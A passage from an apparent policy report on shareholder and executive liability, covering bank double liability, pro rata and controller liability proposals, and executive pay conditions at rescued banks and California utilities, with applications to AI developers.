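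Depositors can also make the bank choose safe loans by threatening to withdraw their money early, which would force the bank to sell its loans at a loss. Suppose they can still get their 90 back today, but they hear a rumour that the loans are risky. Under limited liability, they do better by withdrawing if they think the chance that the rumour is true is more than about 2 percent. Under double liability, they would recover 10 even if the bank failed, so they don't withdraw until that chance reaches about 6 percent. A bank that knows its depositors are slower to withdraw has less reason to avoid risky loans.

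Doubling owners' liability could reduce bank risk, increase it or leave it unchanged, according to Liberty Street Economics (2018), the New York Fed's blog. Risk could increase because better-protected creditors have less reason to discipline a bank, but this applies only to creditors who can monitor a company and withdraw their money. People whom a company injures by accident usually can do neither, so compensating them would not weaken any discipline they had imposed.

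### What happened to banks under each rule

Besides the studies already mentioned, the main comparisons of banks under different liability laws are by the economists Richard Grossman (2001) and Benjamin Esty (1998). The table shows how the study designs differ.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldunate and colleagues | About 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states, 1929 to February 1933 | Closures, takeovers and emergency share issues | Distress 29 percent higher under limited liability |
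| Anderson and colleagues | 302 banks in New York and New Jersey, 1925 to 1932 | Cash and capital before the Depression, deposits before and during it | No clear difference in cash or capital; steadier deposits under double liability in the Depression |
| Grossman | State totals, 1892 to 1930 | Bank failures | Fewer failures under double liability in normal times, more in crises |
| Esty | State banks in the early 20th century | Risky assets and swings in value | Less risk under stricter liability |
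| Mitchener and Richardson | State totals, 1910 to 1955 | Leverage | Lower under double liability |
| Bodenhorn | Early American banks | Leverage | Higher after banks came under double liability |

The best evidence comes from Aldunate and colleagues, because they followed individual banks until the banks got into trouble. They matched six states with limited liability, such as New Jersey and Missouri, to six neighbours with double liability, such as New York and Kentucky. The two areas in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, and their national banks failed at similar rates. All national banks had double liability, so this suggested that the Depression had hit both areas about equally hard. They also left out banks with no counterpart of similar size across the border.

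Just under 29 percent of the state banks with double liability got into trouble, compared with 37 percent of those with limited liability. The rate was higher for banks with limited liability in all eight pairs of areas. These banks were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to be taken over, and a takeover in those years usually meant the bank had lost much of its capital.

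An assessment on shareholders raises money only after a bank has failed, so it cannot keep the bank open. If banks with double liability failed less often, it was probably because somebody behaved differently beforehand. The study is therefore more useful for judging deterrence than a comparison of banks with more and less capital, since extra capital also absorbs losses.

The result depends on only 12 states, and a state with limited liability might have differed from its neighbour in other ways. The researchers found no consistent difference in how strict other bank regulation was. Controlling for all their measures of regulation together reduced the gap from 8.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Using national banks to adjust for local conditions increased it to about 10 points, but made the estimate too imprecise to be statistically significant at the usual level.

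Anderson and colleagues made a narrower comparison, using small-town banks in New York and New Jersey that belonged to the Federal Reserve System and therefore faced nearly identical rules. Only the state banks in New Jersey had limited liability. They measured the gap between state and national banks in New Jersey and subtracted the same gap in New York, which should remove any difference between state and national banks that was common to both states.

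Before the Depression, the New Jersey state banks did not hold significantly less cash or capital than this comparison predicts. During the Depression, they lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. The researchers conclude that double liability made depositors less likely to run, and that this may have cancelled its effect on owners.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in cash or leverage in 1928. Two banks can hold the same cash and capital while one makes much worse loans. Balance sheets at the time did not show which loans were bad, so the difference would appear only when borrowers stopped paying. In the states Aldunate and colleagues studied, unpaid loans were the most important reason for the extra closures, well ahead of heavy withdrawals.

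Depositors may have left banks with limited liability because they had less protection there or because those banks were financially weaker. Anderson and colleagues controlled for cash and capital but not for the quality of loans, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Both probably contributed. Banks with limited liability also paid higher interest on deposits throughout, which suggests that depositors understood the difference in liability and wanted compensation for it.

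The older studies are less informative. Grossman found that double liability was associated with fewer bank failures in ordinary years but more in crises, while a later study of the period before 1863 found that it helped during the Panic of 1837 and had no significant effect in calmer years. State totals can hide or exaggerate an effect because they mix large city banks with tiny rural ones, which failed far more often in the Depression. Descriptions of Esty's sample also differ. Aldunate and colleagues describe 84 listed banks in California, Illinois and Missouri, whereas Salter and colleagues describe 27 California banks that moved from unlimited to double liability. If the second description is right, Esty's results compare double liability with unlimited liability, not limited liability.

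A study of New England bankers by Peter Koudijs and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect on managers. It compared bankers who married before and after new marital property laws protected part of a household's wealth from a banker's creditors. All of them worked under double liability, but those who married after the change had less to lose. According to Aldunate and colleagues' summary of the results, banks whose managers had less personal liability made riskier loans in the 1870s and lost more capital after the Panic of 1873. This supports the idea that managers respond to what they personally stand to lose, at least when they also own much of the bank.

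### Why banks with double liability sometimes borrowed more

Studies disagree about whether double liability reduced bank leverage, the share of a bank's funding that comes from borrowing, including deposits. Mitchener and Richardson found that banks whose owners had more to lose borrowed less, as one might expect. Bodenhorn found that they borrowed more, and Macey and Miller also found that banks with double liability often operated with less capital.

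The most likely explanation is that depositors counted the shareholders' promise as part of their security. The owners of a bank with $20 of capital and limited liability can lose $20, as can the owners of a bank with $10 of capital and double liability. If the owners can all pay, depositors are equally protected at both banks, so they may accept the second bank's smaller capital. Its measured leverage is higher only because half of the owners' commitment does not appear on its balance sheet.

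The owners of the second bank can also keep using the other 10 until the bank fails, which made double liability attractive to people whose wealth was in a farm or a shop. But the second bank fails after losing 10, while the first can lose 20 before it fails. A promise to pay later therefore gives owners the same reason to be careful but leaves the bank less able to survive bad luck.

Leverage is therefore poor evidence of whether double liability encouraged or prevented recklessness. Much of Mitchener and Richardson's result also comes from the years when states were abolishing the rule. At least 15 states abolished it only for banks that joined the new deposit insurance system, and at least 12 required banks to hold more surplus first, so it is hard to tell which of these changes affected borrowing.

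### The repeal of 1933 to 1937

Congress ended double liability for national banks in two steps. In 1933 it exempted shares issued after June 16 of that year. In 1935 it allowed banks to end the liability on their older shares starting July 1, 1937, if they gave six months' notice. Most prominent banks did so on the first possible day. A few never gave notice, and in 1953 Congress told the Comptroller to give it for them. Most states also ended double liability during the 1930s and 1940s.

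Hardship among small shareholders was one reason. Many had first bought bank shares during the stock market boom of the 1920s, and others had inherited them from relatives who had once helped run the bank. They had no influence over its lending and may not have understood what they could owe. In the Depression they lost their shares, then received a bill when many were already in financial trouble. The assessments became so common that they led to a political movement against the rule.

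The government also wanted investors to put new money into banks, but few people wanted shares in a struggling bank if its failure would leave them owing more money. The 1933 exemption for new shares made it safer to invest while leaving the old shareholders liable.

Federal deposit insurance, which Congress also created in 1933, made double liability seem unnecessary. Insured depositors no longer needed a claim on shareholders, and a bank could no longer attract many of them by pointing to its owners' wealth. Banks therefore had little reason to defend a rule that made their shares harder to sell. After paying a failed bank's depositors, the new insurer gave up their claims on the shareholders, so double liability had little effect even at banks still subject to it.

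Congress partly replaced double liability with a requirement that banks retain some of their earnings. In 1934 the Comptroller had suggested that banks build up a surplus equal to their common stock, to restore the protection creditors stood to lose. The 1935 Act required national banks to set aside a tenth of their net earnings until their surplus reached that level. Shareholders now had to leave money in the bank in advance to absorb losses, instead of promising to pay after a failure.

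### Whether the rule had failed

More than a third of the commercial banks that existed in 1929 had disappeared by the end of the crisis, and most depositors at failed banks lost money. Many people at the time took this as proof that double liability did not work. Salter and colleagues think the Depression was too unusual to settle the question, but they concede that the rule could not protect banks from shocks that started elsewhere in the economy.

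Macey and Miller argued that the country "took a wrong turn" when it replaced double liability with government deposit insurance. They saw the repeal as a political decision that made little economic sense. Aldunate and colleagues' results partly support them, since they suggest that the banking crisis would have been worse without double liability.

Double liability compensated depositors poorly when they needed it most, because the slump that ruined the banks also ruined many of the shareholders who were supposed to pay. This problem would be less serious if one company failed in otherwise good times, since its shareholders would still have their other savings. Double liability probably did reduce bank failures, but not nearly enough to prevent a collapse.

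In *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020) propose a version of double liability for the largest financial firms. If the government had to rescue a firm or wind it up, its shareholders would owe an additional amount, set in advance by law and higher for firms with closer ties to the rest of the financial system. They argue that the idea is more practical now because pension funds and other institutions own most shares. They expect shareholders to lose enough to stop counting on a bailout, but not to cover all the damage from a failure.

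## Making shareholders liable for harm to outsiders

Limited liability is easiest to defend where people can bargain over it, so the case for it is weaker for accident victims than for bank depositors. Depositors can find out who owns a bank, ask for more interest or choose another bank. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients never dealt with the model's developer, so they had no chance to ask for better terms.

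Hansmann and Kraakman based their 1991 proposal on this difference. They would keep limited liability for a company's debts to lenders and suppliers. But if a company could not pay the damages it owed for a tort (a wrongful harm to others), its shareholders would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to the fraction of the company they owned. This is known as pro rata liability.

### A holder of 0.1 percent

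Suppose an AI developer worth $20 billion causes $30 billion of harm. It pays out everything it has, which leaves $10 billion of the judgment unpaid. If shareholders owe the rest in proportion to their stakes, an investor who owns 0.1 percent loses shares worth $20 million and owes another $10 million, for a total of 0.1 percent of the harm. If every shareholder pays, the owners together bear all $30 billion. Double liability would add very little here, because it caps each shareholder's extra payment at the par value of their shares, which companies now tend to set at a tiny fraction of the share price.

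Under a pro rata rule, each shareholder owes only her proportional share of the unpaid damages, even if other shareholders cannot pay. Partnerships usually follow a harsher rule, joint and several liability, under which victims can collect the whole debt from any owner. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 percent and two hoteliers with no money own the rest. If a fire leaves $200 million of damages unpaid, the investor owes $10 million under the pro rata rule but could owe all $200 million under joint and several liability. The harsher rule collects more, but it forces investors to keep track of their fellow shareholders' wealth, which is impractical when shares change hands every day.

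### The argument, premise by premise

1. A company takes enough care only if its owners expect to pay for all the harm it does.
2. Lenders and suppliers can protect themselves against a company that may not be able to pay, by charging more or demanding a guarantee from its owners. Accident victims cannot.
3. Investors who could owe money after a disaster will pay less for shares in dangerous companies. Managers who care about the share price will therefore spend more on safety.
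4. A pro rata bill depends only on the investor's own stake, so investors can spread the risk by owning shares in many companies.
5. Courts can collect enough of the money to make the threat credible.

Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that anyone who favours limited liability for torts should have to justify it. They leave open whether the benefits of ending it would exceed the costs.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because managers can sell their shares before the harm appears and investors often cannot see how careful a company is. Hansmann and Kraakman expect investors with more at stake to demand better information. They also point out that shareholders bear the loss when a company pays damages. Anyone who thinks these losses don't influence managers should therefore also doubt that ordinary damages deter companies. That is a fair challenge to critics, but it doesn't show that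 managers respond to shareholders' losses.

The proposal could help even if managers ignored it. Dangerous companies would have to offer investors a higher return, so fewer of them would find the money to start or grow. This could matter a lot for AI developers, which need to raise enormous sums.

### Which shareholders would pay

Shares may change hands many times between a company's mistake and a court judgment. Charging whoever owned the shares when the harm occurred would be hard to administer, because some harms, such as asbestos disease, build up over ten or twenty years. Charging whoever owns them at the time of the judgment would let shareholders avoid liability by selling beforehand.

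Hansmann and Kraakman would place liability on whoever holds shares on the earliest of three dates: the day victims file their claims, the day managers learn that claims are highly probable, and the day the company dissolves without a successor. Anyone who buys later owes nothing, so the shares can keep trading while the case goes on.

Under this rule, if an investor backs a reckless model release in 2027 and sells their shares in 2028, the buyer rather than the investor pays for an attack that nobody foresees until 2029. The investor would have received a lower price if buyers had understood the risk, but buyers may miss the risks of a new AI model.

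### Shares that drift out of reach

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 1992 that trading in financial markets would defeat the proposal. People whose assets courts could not reach would buy the shares in risky companies. Investors with money to lose would buy safer shares and use derivatives (contracts whose value follows a share price) to get much the same returns.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, identified four ways of escaping shareholder liability in Grundfest's article and proposed a way to block each.

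- A company could raise most of its money through convertible bonds, which investors can later exchange for shares, and leave only a sliver of ordinary shares with owners who have no other assets. Courts could treat the bonds as shares when a company had clearly used them to avoid liability.
- A bank could set up a fund that held shares in one risky company and nothing else, then sell investors debt and options in the fund. Courts could divide the bill among those investors.
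- Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth suing. Congress could send all the claims to one court and make shareholders who refused to pay cover the cost of collecting from them.
- Foreign shareholders might live in countries that refused to enforce the judgment. Companies in dangerous industries could have to keep at least 60 percent of their ownership among people and institutions that American courts can reach, or else buy a very large amount of insurance.

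The first two answers are convincing, since courts stopped similar tricks by bank shareholders under double liability. The answer on foreign shareholders is weaker, because Hansmann and Kraakman admit that they chose the 60 percent figure arbitrarily, and it would still leave up to 40 percent of ownership out of reach. The insurance alternative would also be of little use to AI developers if insurers will not sell them enough cover.

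### Suing shareholders in fifty states

Janet Cooper Alexander, also at Stanford, argued that a single state could not impose the rule. In Alexander's view, the law of a company's state of incorporation determines whether its shareholders are liable, and courts in other states have no constitutional power over passive investors who live outside those states.

*A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) tests this view on an invented chemical company. A gas leak at its Illinois plant kills 2,000 people, maims 8,000 and leads to $10 billion in damages. The subsidiary that owns the plant has $20 million, and the parent company has $5 billion. If Illinois has adopted pro rata liability, its law would let the victims take all of the parent's assets and collect nearly $5 billion more from the parent's shareholders. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware,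 and as Hansmann and Kraakman understand Alexander's reading, Delaware law would limit the victims to the subsidiary's $20 million.

Some old precedent supports Hansmann and Kraakman. California once had a pro rata rule, and in 1901 and 1914 the Supreme Court allowed the state to enforce it against shareholders who lived elsewhere. The 1914 case, *Thomas v. Matthiessen*, concerned an Arizona company whose charter ruled out personal liability. Alexander replies that those shareholders had in effect accepted California's law by planning to do business there.

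Both sides agree that Congress could solve the problem, and Alexander describes a federal law that would do so. The objection therefore matters mainly to a state acting alone, which could expect years of litigation before anyone knew whether its rule applied to investors elsewhere.

### The cost to ordinary investors

Hansmann and Kraakman think pro rata liability is unlikely to ruin pensioners who own a few shares, though many people imagine it would. They doubt that even a catastrophic judgment would leave more than about five times a listed company's value unpaid. At that limit, a small investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, and a large institution with 0.2 percent of its assets in the company would owe 1 percent of them. Drivers already face unlimited liability, yet few stop driving or buy exceptionally high insurance cover.

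An AI catastrophe could exceed the assumed maximum. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused the million deaths in Weil's example, valued at $10 trillion, shareholders would owe $9 trillion. The small investor would owe $45,000 on a stake of $5,000. Her other shares might also have collapsed, since a disaster that large would damage companies across the economy. Spreading her investments, which works well against an oil spill, would therefore protect her much less.

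The rule would also make it riskier to own a large stake in one company. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that this could leave fewer big shareholders to supervise managers, though they expect the loss to be small.

More generally, full liability could shrink companies that do more good than harm. *Limited shareholder liability on corporate tort rethink* (Hou, 2023) presents a model in which more liability makes a company more careful but also raises its costs, so it produces less. In this model, limited liability can be the better rule if outsiders gain a lot from the company's growth, as they may when it has advanced technology and little competition. Full liability suits competitive markets in which rivals can easily copy the product. AI developers have advanced technology, but their competitors often release similar products within months, so the model doesn't clearly support either rule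 for them.

### Shell companies and owners with little to lose

Pro rata liability would end the simplest form of evasion, the thinly funded subsidiary, because a parent that owns all of a subsidiary would owe all of the subsidiary's unpaid damages. But the parent could instead sell the dangerous business to someone with little other wealth, who could go bankrupt if the business caused harm.

Some oil companies were already considering such arrangements in 1990. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American property and move his family to Switzerland, out of reach of American courts.

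Hansmann and Kraakman expect few people to be able to do this on a large scale. The buyer must be rich enough to finance a chemical plant but have little other wealth, and must be able to run the plant and willing to risk bankruptcy. Lenders will not provide most of the money, because specialised equipment is hard to resell if the business fails. Tankers and trucks are easier to resell, so for shipping and trucking Hansmann and Kraakman would add safety rules or compulsory insurance.

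AI falls somewhere in between. A company can rent computing power instead of building a plant, so it could fairly easily move a risky project into a new firm with few assets. Shielding an entire leading developer from liability this way would be much harder, because most buyers who could afford it would have a lot to lose.

### Whether unpaid victims are a real problem

In *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?* (2020), the lawyer Daniel Schley calls limited liability "a phantom problem" because companies so rarely fail to compensate their victims. Directors and officers decide how much money a company keeps to pay its debts, so Schley would hold shareholders liable only if they controlled that decision and were careless about it.

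The asbestos manufacturer Manville concealed the dangers of its products for decades and filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing more than 16,500 lawsuits. According to Hou, a compensation fund of over $2 billion ran so low that by 2019 successful claimants were receiving 5.1 percent of what they were owed, yet no shareholder had to contribute.

Counting bankruptcies also understates the problem. If a company worth $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its victims cannot collect more than $3 billion, so they may settle for $2.5 billion to avoid the risk and delay of a trial. The company survives, and three-quarters of the harm goes uncompensated without a bankruptcy. Schley's point about control is stronger, and it helps explain why some reformers would exempt ordinary shareholders from liability.

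### Glasgow in 1878 and California until 1931

The City of Glasgow Bank failed in October 1878, owing about £5 million more than it had. Its shareholders had unlimited liability, and the solvent ones had to make up for those who could not pay. The liquidators first demanded £500 for every £100 of stock, which would have covered most of the gap if everyone had paid. So many shareholders went bankrupt that the liquidators then demanded another £2,250 for every £100. Even trustees who held stock for others had to pay personally.

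The depositors got their money back, but most of the shareholders were ruined. Parliament passed a law in 1879 that made it easier for banks to limit their shareholders' liability, and most large British banks soon did so.

A pro rata rule would have spared the richer shareholders the second demand, but everyone would still have faced the first, which was enough to bankrupt many people. The failure also shows a limit to deterrence. Shareholders with everything to lose did not stop the reckless lending, because they did not know about it. The directors had hidden the bank's bad loans behind false accounts, and courts sent them to prison for it.

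From 1849 until 1931, shareholders in California were liable pro rata for their companies' debts, including ordinary loans as well as damages. The state's industry still grew. *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (Weinstein 2005) reports that earlier research found no detectable effect on shareholders' wealth when the state adopted limited liability.

If pro rata liability had been a heavy burden on investors, share prices should have risen when it ended. The result supports Hansmann and Kraakman's claim that stock markets can work under such a rule. Schley concludes instead that shareholders had nothing to gain from limited liability because they could not shift costs onto victims anyway. But damages large enough to bankrupt a listed company were rare at the time, so investors may have thought the rule would never cost them anything. If so, it would not have deterred them much.

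American Express kept unlimited liability until 1965 and appears to have been the last publicly traded American company to have it, according to *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008). The company once faced claims larger than the market value of all its shares. The working paper *Don't Leave Home Without It* reports that the company eventually settled them at a cost of $32 million after tax. Investors had therefore kept trading shares in a large company despite real personal risk.

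More recent evidence from Canada suggests the opposite. Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021) studied income trusts, a type of publicly traded business whose investors had unlimited liability until the provinces changed their laws. The trusts' market value rose around the time of the changes. The trusts then invested more and attracted more institutional investors, but they also took more risk. The effects were stronger for energy trusts, which could face larger claims.

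These cases suggest that limited liability is worth little to investors in safe companies and more to investors in dangerous ones. An investor in an AI developer would probably care about it more than the average Californian shareholder did in 1931. Pro rata liability would then affect AI developers' behaviour more, but it would also make raising money more expensive for them.

### Charging only the people in control

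The strongest evidence that liability changes owners' behaviour comes from shareholders who control the company. Akey and Appel studied parent companies and found that their plants polluted 5 to 9 percent more once the *Bestfoods* ruling protected the parents from cleanup bills. They found no sign that parents had moved production between plants, which rules that out as an explanation for the increase. The economist Oren Sussman, commenting on the study in *Discussion* (2019), called its execution careful. But an AI catastrophe is neither routine nor easy to measure, unlike pollution, which a parent company can measure and adjust.

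Nina Mendelson, another law professor, proposed in 2002 that only controlling shareholders should have unlimited liability. LoPucki develops this idea into a proposed federal law on "controller liability", which would cover every company doing business in the United States, including AI developers. Mendelson would hold shareholders liable if they were able to control the company, while LoPucki would hold liable anyone who actually controlled it, even someone who owned no shares.

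Suppose again that $10 billion of damages is unpaid. The table shows what three of the shareholders would owe under each rule.

| Shareholder | Pro rata liability | Joint and several liability | Controller liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who owns 20 percent and controls the company | $2 billion | Up to $10 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Pension fund that owns 5 percent | $500 million | Up to $10 billion | Nothing |
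| Investor who owns 0.1 percent | $10 million | Up to $10 billion | Nothing |

If the founder has $3 billion outside the company, victims would collect only that $3 billion under controller liability. Under pro rata liability, they would collect $2 billion from the founder and could collect up to $8 billion from the other shareholders. They would get more under pro rata liability if courts collected more than an eighth of what the other shareholders owed. Receivers of failed American banks collected about half. Controller liability is therefore worse for compensating victims of a very large harm.

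LoPucki's proposal is probably the better deterrent, because it puts the largest possible loss on the person who makes the decisions. It would also hold liable the person who was in control at the time of the wrongful act, even if the harm came later. A founder who ordered a reckless release in 2027 and sold out in 2028 would still be liable for a resulting attack in 2029. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, the founder would not be liable.

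Controller liability would also avoid most of the problems with collecting damages. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands, and small investors could keep their diversified portfolios. LoPucki would require controllers abroad to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States. Those who did not pay a judgment would lose access to the American market, which is a serious threat to anyone running a large AI developer.

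Hansmann and Kraakman considered making only some shareholders liable and rejected the idea. If only owners of more than half the shares were liable, a parent company could keep 49 percent of a subsidiary and still run it, because the other shareholders would be too scattered to outvote it. LoPucki's test of actual control is harder to escape this way, but courts would have to decide who controlled the company. That could be difficult at a company such as Anthropic, where voting power does not depend only on share ownership. If nobody controls a company, the rule might not make any shareholder liable.

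LoPucki also cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Simkovic that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about 20 percent of American economic output. LoPucki thinks the true figure is probably much higher. The estimate covers businesses of every kind, so we can't infer from it how much AI developers would change their behavior under the proposed law.

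### Paying for limited liability, or losing it afterwards

Valaquenta, in *Of Equitable Liability*, suggests that shareholders should have to buy their protection from liability as certificates from a regulated insurer, which would cover any harm beyond what the company could pay for. The price would rise with the danger, so investors would pay for the risk before any disaster. They could still trade their shares.

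This would deal with investors who sell early, because they would have paid for cover while they owned the shares. But it requires someone to estimate the chance of harms that have never happened and to hold enough money to pay for them. Insurers are already excluding AI from ordinary policies, so they may refuse to sell these certificates or charge more than almost any investor would pay.

A proposal that circulated in September 2026 would instead remove the protection after a disaster. A legislature could declare a particular AI company an "unlimited liability corporation" because of what it had done. Victims could then pursue the personal assets of its chief executive, chief financial officer and other decision makers, and perhaps those of its shareholders. The hope is that the possibility of such a law will make executives more careful and that none will ever be passed.

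American legislatures probably could not remove limited liability from a particular company after it causes harm, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Executives might also discount a threat that depends on what angry politicians decide years later. A general law that removed limited liability from all developers of powerful models before any harm occurred would have a better chance in court. Some countries, including Britain, already let companies choose unlimited liability, but an AI developer has little reason to do so while its competitors can raise money without it.

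## Executive pay conditions attached to public support: bank rescues and California's wildfire fund

Companies may agree to put their executives' pay at risk in return for public money. The American government limited pay at the banks it rescued in 2008. California set conditions on pay in 2019, when it created a fund to cover damage from wildfires started by power companies. A government that promised to cover an AI developer's largest losses could ask for the same.

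### The American bank rescue

In October 2008, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the Treasury used to buy shares in hundreds of banks. A bank that took the money had to recover any senior executive's bonus based on figures that later proved materially inaccurate. In February 2009, when most large banks already had the money, Congress tightened the terms. At the largest recipients, the five top executives and the next 20 best-paid employees could receive no bonuses except restricted shares worth up to a third of their annual pay, and the clawback now covered all 25 of them.

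Congress exempted bonuses promised in contracts signed by February 11, 2009, which avoided the kind of dispute the Swiss government later had over Credit Suisse. But the exemption also protected about $165 million in retention bonuses at the insurer AIG, for staff of the division whose losses had nearly bankrupted the company. Some of the staff returned money under public pressure.

Like Rule 10D-1, the TARP clawback applied only to pay based on false figures, so it did not reach bankers who had reported their disastrous loans accurately. It seems to have recovered little or nothing. Kenneth Feinberg, whom the Treasury appointed to oversee pay at the firms that needed the most help, also reviewed earlier payments at 419 recipients of TARP money. In 2010 he criticised about $1.6 billion of payments at 17 firms but did not ask for any of it back.

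The pay limits gave banks a reason to repay early. Ten large banks returned $68 billion in June 2009. The economists Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu found that banks often cited the limits as a reason for leaving the rescue program, and that banks with highly paid chief executives were more likely to leave early. Healthier banks also left sooner, so pay was only part of the explanation. Early repayment returned taxpayers' money but ended the government's control over pay at the banks that paid the most.

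### How California's wildfire fund pays claims

California's power companies must pay for fires their equipment ignites, even if they were not negligent (Fortune, 2026). In January 2019 the largest of them, PG&E, filed for bankruptcy because of such claims. That July the state passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a $21 billion fund, half of which was to come from customers and half from the companies' shareholders.

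After a fire, victims and their insurers claim against the company. It pays roughly the first $1 billion of a year's claims, usually from insurance, and the fund covers the rest. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the companies, later decides whether the company acted reasonably. The company must repay the fund only if it did not, and only for the costs the commission disallows. Its repayments over three years are capped at 20 percent of the equity invested in its power network.

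The cap does not apply if the company consciously disregarded other people's safety or lacked a valid safety certificate, according to the law firm Nossaman's article *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund and Overhauls California's Approach*. If the company has a certificate, the commission also presumes that it acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise (Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*).

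Suppose a company has $15 billion of equity in its network and its equipment starts a fire that causes $11 billion of damage. Insurance pays $1 billion and the fund pays $10 billion. If the commission disallows the whole $10 billion, the company repays $3 billion if it has a certificate and $10 billion if it does not. The certificate is worth $7 billion to shareholders in this case.

### What the law requires of executive pay

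A certificate lasts for 12 months, and a company must meet seven conditions to get one. Two of them concern pay. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency known as Energy Safety, must approve the structure of executives' pay, although Energy Safety does not set the salaries themselves. California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 8389* sets these terms:

- Bonuses must promote safety as a priority and protect the company's financial stability, using measures that are "measurable and enforceable".
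- Most of an executive's pay must depend on objective performance measures, with strict limits on guaranteed cash and no guaranteed bonuses.
- A significant part must depend on the company's long-term performance. The company can pay this part in its own shares, but must hold or defer it for at least three years.
- The company must minimise other benefits that do not serve shareholders or taxpayers.

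Under the harshest term of Section 8389, which is optional, a pay structure "may include" tying all bonuses to safety and denying all of them if the company causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone. The section does not require companies to take back pay that executives have already received. A draft of another bill from the same session did provide for recovering bonuses already paid, so the California Legislature had considered the idea.

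### What Edison's plan rewards

Southern California Edison, a subsidiary of Edison International, supplies power to much of the region around Los Angeles. Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) includes the scorecard used to set the 2025 bonus of its chief executive, Pedro Pizarro. A score of 100 would have earned him his target bonus of $1.9 million, and the maximum score was 200.

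| Goals | Points at target | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire prevention and public safety | 30 | 47 |
| Employee safety | 10 | 17 |
| Cybersecurity, quality of work and capital spending | 10 | 11 |
| Core earnings | 40 | 54 |
| Other business goals | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 140 |

Edison counts the first three rows as "safety and resiliency", which makes up half of the target score. But that half includes goals such as spending the capital budget and getting staff to spot fake phishing emails. Meeting the target of 37 reported fires in high-risk areas was worth only 6 points. Edison reported 29, which earned the maximum of 12 points, or about $230,000 for Pizarro. He received about $1 million for core earnings.

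The scorecard counts the number of fires, so a fire that destroys a town lowers an executive's score no more than one that burns a patch of grass. Core earnings can also exclude large one-off items such as lawsuit outcomes, so the cost of a fire may not lower the earnings score either.

The plan allows the board to reduce or eliminate bonuses if a failure of Edison's system seriously injures members of the public. The board's pay committee made no such deduction for 2025.

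### Bonuses after the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire broke out near Los Angeles on January 7, 2025, killing 19 people and damaging or destroying more than 10,000 structures (Insurance Journal, *Edison Is Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire*, 2026). Edison CEO Pedro Pizarro has said that a leading theory is that a transmission line the company had not used for 50 years briefly carried current again. In August 2026, the county fire department concluded in a report that Edison's equipment had sparked the fire (Stone, *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*, 2026).

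The pay committee had decided on the 2025 bonuses that February. It cut those of Pizarro and two executives at the utility by about 40 percent, and those of some others by about 20 percent. But it applied the cuts to scores of 140 percent or more, so Pizarro and Steven Powell, who ran the utility, still received 84 percent of their target bonuses. Pizarro received $1.61 million, which was $1.07 million less than he would have received without the cut, and down from $1.80 million for 2024. Powell received $629,000, only about $6,000 less than the year before. The third executive, Jill Anderson, received about 97 percent of her target because the committee had scored her individual performance at 115 percent.

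The committee said the cut did not reflect the executives' performance, and that it expected Edison to be able to show it had acted as a reasonable utility would. California law makes shareholders fund officers' pay, according to a bill summary on LegiPlex, so shareholders kept the $1.8 million that the top three executives lost. None of it went to people who had lost homes, though Edison separately donated $2 million to the community.

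The committee also cut the wrong year's pay. Lawsuits blame Edison for failing to remove the unused line, and because the fire started in the first week of 2025, the alleged failure occurred in earlier years. The committee sets each year's bonuses the following February, so it could have cut the 2024 bonuses a few weeks after the fire, but Pizarro received 95 percent of his target for that year.

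Edison's clawback policies cover financial restatements and misconduct such as fraud, so poor maintenance alone would probably not trigger them. The company pays annual bonuses in cash without deferring them, so it had already paid the 2025 bonuses when the county published its findings.

Petersen reported in *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire* that Pizarro's total pay rose by 20 percent in 2025, the year of the fire, to $16.6 million, and Powell's by more than 65 percent. These figures overstate the increase because they include the cost of security guards after the fires and changes in the estimated value of pensions. Without those items, Pizarro's pay still rose by about 1 percent and Powell's by 19 percent.

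### What executives lost on their shares

Edison's better defence is that its executives lost money on their shares. The awards that four of them held when the fire started had lost nearly 40 percent of their value by February 2026. Some of their performance shares, which pay out only if Edison's shareholders do well compared with those of other utilities, became worthless. This supports the three-year deferral rule, since executives could not have sold unvested shares before the fire.

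But that calculation leaves out awards made after the fire. In March 2025 Pizarro received options to buy 306,346 shares at $55.27 each. A year later the share price was about $73, so the options had a paper gain of $5.4 million, five times the cut to his bonus. Two-thirds of the options had not yet vested.

The committee also moved the starting date for measuring returns on new performance shares from January 1 to March 1, so the fall in the share price after the fire did not count against executives. The committee reasonably explained that the old method could have encouraged excessive risk-taking. Pizarro would have received about 200,000 of these shares instead of 33,829, with a 90 percent chance that they would pay nothing and a small chance of a huge payout. Still, Edison executives now have reason to expect that a disaster will not reduce their next awards.

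The wildfire fund also protects the share price. Edison expects the fund to cover most or all of its payments to victims and insurers, and Petersen cites this protection as one reason Edison's profit rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025. California therefore weakened the penalty executives would otherwise suffer as shareholders, while asking for a pay structure meant to make them careful.

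### Whether the condition changed behaviour

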